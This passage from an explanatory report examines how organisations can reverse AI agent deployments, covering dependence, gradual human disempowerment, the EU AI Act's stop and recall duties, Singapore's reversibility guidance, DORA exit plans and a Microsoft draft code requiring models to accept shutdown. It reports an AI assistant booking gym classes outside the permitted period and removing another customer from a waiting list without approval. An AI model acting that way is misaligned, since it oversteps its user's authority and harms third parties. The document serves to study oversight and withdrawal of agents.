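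Small dependencies can also build up quickly. Johnston and colleagues tracked "skills", reusable instructions that let Codex repeat a complicated job in a set way. The share of active weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on March 1, 2026 to 26.6% on June 11. Any user can delete a skill in seconds, but recovering the habits and knowledge it replaced may take longer. The increase doesn't prove dependence, since some of those users may have been trying skills out of curiosity.

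Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process across whole societies. They argue that as individuals and institutions follow their local incentives, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small shifts, without any AI system seizing power. Governments now depend on citizens for taxes and labour, which gives them a reason to look after citizens' interests. If AI did most of the work, governments would have less reason to do so, and people would be less able to correct course. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and, in the worst case, lead to human extinction.

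Their argument concerns far more capable AI than a claims agent, and it remains disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A society in that much trouble might not be able to keep building data centres. But one part of the argument applies to ordinary companies now. An insurer that plans to hire experienced clerks if its agent fails is relying on other insurers to keep training them, and if every insurer makes the same plan, none of them will train clerks.

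Reviewing each deployment separately won't reveal this, so somebody has to look at the total. The company with ten departments could ask every quarter how many people it would need if all the agents using one model stopped on the same day, and refuse new deployments when that number exceeds a set limit. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking similar totals nationally, such as AI's share of economic output. They call limits on AI's influence mostly stopgaps, because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it. An internal limit has the same weakness, since the department with the most profitable agent will be the first to ask for an exception.

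### Choosing between the designs

The gain from deep integration can outweigh a high walk-back cost. Without that gain, the insurer's reversible design was cheaper if the chance of withdrawal exceeded 20%. If deep integration would earn an extra £1 million before any withdrawal, that threshold rises to 70%. If it would earn more than £1.6 million, the deep design is cheaper even if the insurer is certain to withdraw the agent eventually. This comparison leaves out any harm the agent does before withdrawal, so it is reliable only when errors are minor or easy to repair.

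An organisation also needs to know how well it understands the agent. A year of checked results from a fixed version, covering the busy season and unusual cases, is good evidence, and much stronger than a supplier's benchmark score. The organisation should judge how severe the agent's errors are separately from how easily people can repair them.

| Deployment | How well people understand it | Likely serious error | Gain from integration | Better design |
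|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading postcodes to route parcels | Well, after years of steady results | A late parcel, easy to redirect | Large | Deep, with little spent on a fallback |
| Labelling claims in the first year | Poorly | Wrong refusals, repairable if found in time | Unknown | Reversible, with a date for reviewing deeper integration |
| Disconnecting suspicious computers | Fairly well | An office offline for an hour | Large, because speed matters | Deep, with authority limited to actions people can undo |
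| Watching for sepsis | Fairly well, from trials | A death | Large, and delay costs lives | Start soon, and keep nurses' own checks |
| Paying new suppliers without approval | Poorly | Money sent to a fraudster | Small | Reversible with approvals, or no agent |

The choice is hard in two cases. In the first, people understand the agent poorly, but it could bring a large gain. They will usually learn more from a trial that includes the redesigned process than from a cautious trial that keeps the old one. In the second, people understand the agent well, but nobody can repair its rare errors. The money is then better spent on preventing errors than on making the agent easy to remove, because people would remove it only after the damage was done.

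The better choice can change during a deployment. If the claims agent does well for a year, the insurer could rebuild its process around it and let more systems use the labels. It would then pay for some integration work twice because it waited. The better choice can also change in the other direction when the supplier replaces the model. A deployment that belonged in the first row of the table may then belong in the second until the insurer has tested the new version.

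## Rules that require a way to stop or leave

The law may require an organisation to remove an AI agent even if the agent is built deeply into its work. Some rules require that people can stop an AI system while it is running. Others require companies to take faulty products out of use or help customers leave their suppliers. Few require anyone to show that the work could continue afterwards.

### A stop button in law

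The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to provide a stop function, and it reserves its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems for recruitment, checking creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, as well as AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The high-risk class therefore covers an agent that sets health insurance prices but probably not one that labels flood claims.

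The text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

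A safe state is easy to picture for a lift but less obvious for a recruitment agent halfway through 200 applications. Halting the agent injures nobody, but the 100 applicants it hasn't reached could miss out on an interview. Someone with the power to reverse an output also can't always undo its effects. A recruiter can overrule the agent's rejection of a candidate, but if the agent has already emailed her, she may have taken another job.

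The company using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority matters because a stop button is of little use to someone who needs a director's permission to press it.

Article 14 clearly covers only one of the five parts of a clean switch-off, which is halting the agent. An employer could comply with it and still have no one left who can review job applications.

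### Taking a product out of use

A provider must also act if it has reason to think that a high-risk system it has sold breaks the Act's rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell distributors and deployers. In the Act, withdrawing a system means keeping it off the market, while recalling it means taking it away from customers who already have it.

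The trigger is a breach of the rules, so a customer could lose a system that was working well. The article gives customers no notice period and doesn't require the provider to help them carry on. They could be in the same position as Anthropic's customers in June 2026, when Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. They must then inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

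Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen 10,000 job applications a month and has kept two recruiters, who can each read 50 applications a day (the figures are invented). The employer discovers that the agent may be rejecting older applicants unfairly, so it has to suspend the agent. In the first month, the recruiters read about 2,000 applications and leave 8,000 unread. The employer has obeyed the law, but most applicants are still waiting. An employer that foresees this has a reason not to look very hard for unfairness.

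### Later deadlines and old systems

None of these duties applies yet. Many were due to start in August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

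The EU said it extended the deadlines because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported objections while the postponement was still under negotiation. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey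 Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, said the timetable gave companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems early.

This exemption may not last as long for agents as for older software, because suppliers often replace the underlying models. If a company swaps in a new model in 2028, a regulator might decide that the swap is a significant change to the design. The exemption could also discourage improvements, because the owner of an old system might put off adding a better stop function in case the redesign brought the whole system under the Act.

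### Voluntary guidance

Most official advice on stopping agents has no legal force. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and contingency processes in case a high-risk system from an outside supplier fails. It also recommends that organisations have ways to replace, disconnect or deactivate a system whose results don't match its intended use, and that people know who is responsible for doing so.

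This list is sensible, and its item on contingencies comes closer to addressing continuity than anything in Article 14. But NIST describes outcomes and sets no time limits or service levels. An organisation could write a page of procedures for each item and never find out whether they work.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK have written more specific advice for agents, which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on May 1. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It advises developers to make it possible to interrupt an agent during a task, reverse its work afterwards and return it to a version known to behave well. It also recommends that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

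The agencies also want organisations to test how they would detect, contain and recover from an attack on an agent. This is a kind of rehearsal, but recovery could simply mean turning the agent back on. They recommend that an agent keep some functions working when others fail, which helps with a partial fault but not when the organisation has to switch off the whole agent.

Keeping agents to low-risk tasks would reduce the need for a fallback, but a task can become more important after launch. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output, and an attacker who takes over a minor connected tool can then change contracts and approve payments.

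Even a task that most people would call low-risk, such as booking a gym class, can harm somebody else. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, the other customer had no say in it, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

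### Singapore's test of reversibility

Singapore's guidance uses reversibility most explicitly. The government launched the first version on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the current version dates from May 20. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

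The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, treats reversibility as one of several factors that determine how much damage an agent could do. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but it can't take back an email sent to an outsider. Actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract or making a sale, may also be hard to reverse. IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

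In one of its case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, applied this to an agent it built to handle its own staff's requests for IT help. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Reversibility | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
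| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Full | Act once the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Correcting links between systems | Partial | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releasing new software | Limited | Nothing |

The scheme is simple enough for other companies to copy, but the first row is too optimistic. Revoking someone's access to a folder of salaries doesn't undo the disclosure, so requests for access to sensitive material belong in at least the second row.

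The scores also apply only to single requests, not to the deployment as a whole. Dayos retired its previous ticketing system in 45 days, which saves it $121,000 a year in licences. If it had to switch the agent off, its engineers would have to handle every request, instead of about 40 in every 100 as they do now, and find another way to track them. Most of the extra requests would be quick, so a small company could probably manage, but a bank with 50,000 staff might not, even if every password reset were reversible.

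IMDA addresses part of this problem by advising organisations to consider how many business processes depend on an agent and how critical those processes are. It also wants employees to maintain their "tradecraft", or working skills, and in May it added detail on how losing those skills can affect business continuity.

### Microsoft's rule for its own models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that puts human control ahead of finishing a task. The models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if they could complete it only by getting around a rule. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

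The code could make a stop button more dependable, but it covers the model's corrigibility, not the customer's fallback. It is also a draft that Microsoft can rewrite.

### The right to switch

A customer that can turn an agent off may still be unable to leave the supplier, because it cannot get its data out or afford the fee for moving.

The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch since September 12, 2025. The supplier can't demand more than two months' notice, and must normally complete the move within 30 days after that. If that is technically unfeasible, the supplier can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once. During the move the supplier must keep providing the service and take care to maintain business continuity. From January 12, 2027, the supplier can't charge for switching.

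An agent sold as an online service would probably qualify. An insurer could then take its claim notes to another supplier in a usable format, which addresses one of the difficulties of reversing a deployment. But its staff would still have to learn which of the new agent's answers to double-check, and their old prompts might not work on the new model. Some of the Act's duties also don't apply to services that a supplier has built mainly for one customer, and a deeply integrated agent is more likely to be one of these.

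The timetable suits a move from one agent to another. But an insurer that wanted to go back to using clerks, and needed five months to recruit and train them, would have to delay giving notice or extend the move.

In a 2026 foresight paper, UK regulators said customers could become locked in to agent providers. The paper only explores problems that may arise, so it gives British customers no right to switch.

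Companies can download the weights of many Chinese AI models and run them on their own computers, so they have no supplier to leave in the usual sense. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

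The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, rather than "years", but it already had contracts with other suppliers. Like some of the Pentagon's contractors, a company might also not know which models are in the software it buys. If the chairs are right about the security risk, there is a case for acting before more systems depend on the models. But companies would lose models they find cheap and easy to adapt. They would also lose some protection against sudden withdrawal, since nobody can remotely suspend a model that runs on the customer's own machines.

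### Who has to test an exit

The strongest continuity rule comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which was not written for AI agents. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching other rules or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients.

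The firm must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. The plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. Under Article 11, all but the smallest firms must test their technology continuity plans at least once a year.

The table compares DORA with the other rules. The AI Act rows cover high-risk systems only.

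| Rule | Who must act | Force and date | Must the work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: stop function | Provider | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 20: correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Provider | Law, same dates | No |
| AI Act, Article 26: suspend use if there is a risk | Deployer | Law, same dates | No |
| NIST framework | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary, since January 2023 | Contingency processes for some outside systems |
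| Six agencies' guidance | Developers, vendors and operators | Advice, since May 2026 | Partly, if only some functions fail |
| Singapore framework | Organisations deploying agents | Voluntary, since January 2026 | Advice on keeping skills |
| Microsoft's code | Microsoft | Draft, with a revision planned for 2027 | No |
| Data Act | Cloud supplier | Law, since September 2025 | Yes, during the switch |
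| DORA, Article 28 | Financial firm | Law, since January 2025 | Yes, with tested plans |

Even DORA doesn't clearly require a firm to rehearse a withdrawal by switching an agent off for a day. Article 28 doesn't specify what a test must involve, and what counts as sufficient depends partly on the firm's size and risks. One insurer might send a day's claims to its clerks and find out how fast they work, while another might only have managers talk through the plan, which wouldn't show this.

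A firm can also satisfy the article by planning to replace one supplier's agent with another's. This is often the cheapest exit, and roughly what the Pentagon did. But if both suppliers build their agents on the same model, suspending that model would stop both agents. DORA requires firms to consider, before signing a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace. A supervisor could also usefully ask which model the replacement runs on.

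The article covers only services from outside suppliers that support critical or important functions. The insurer's labelling agent might not have been covered in its first week but probably would be after two years. If the insurer waited until then to write its exit plan, withdrawing would already be expensive.
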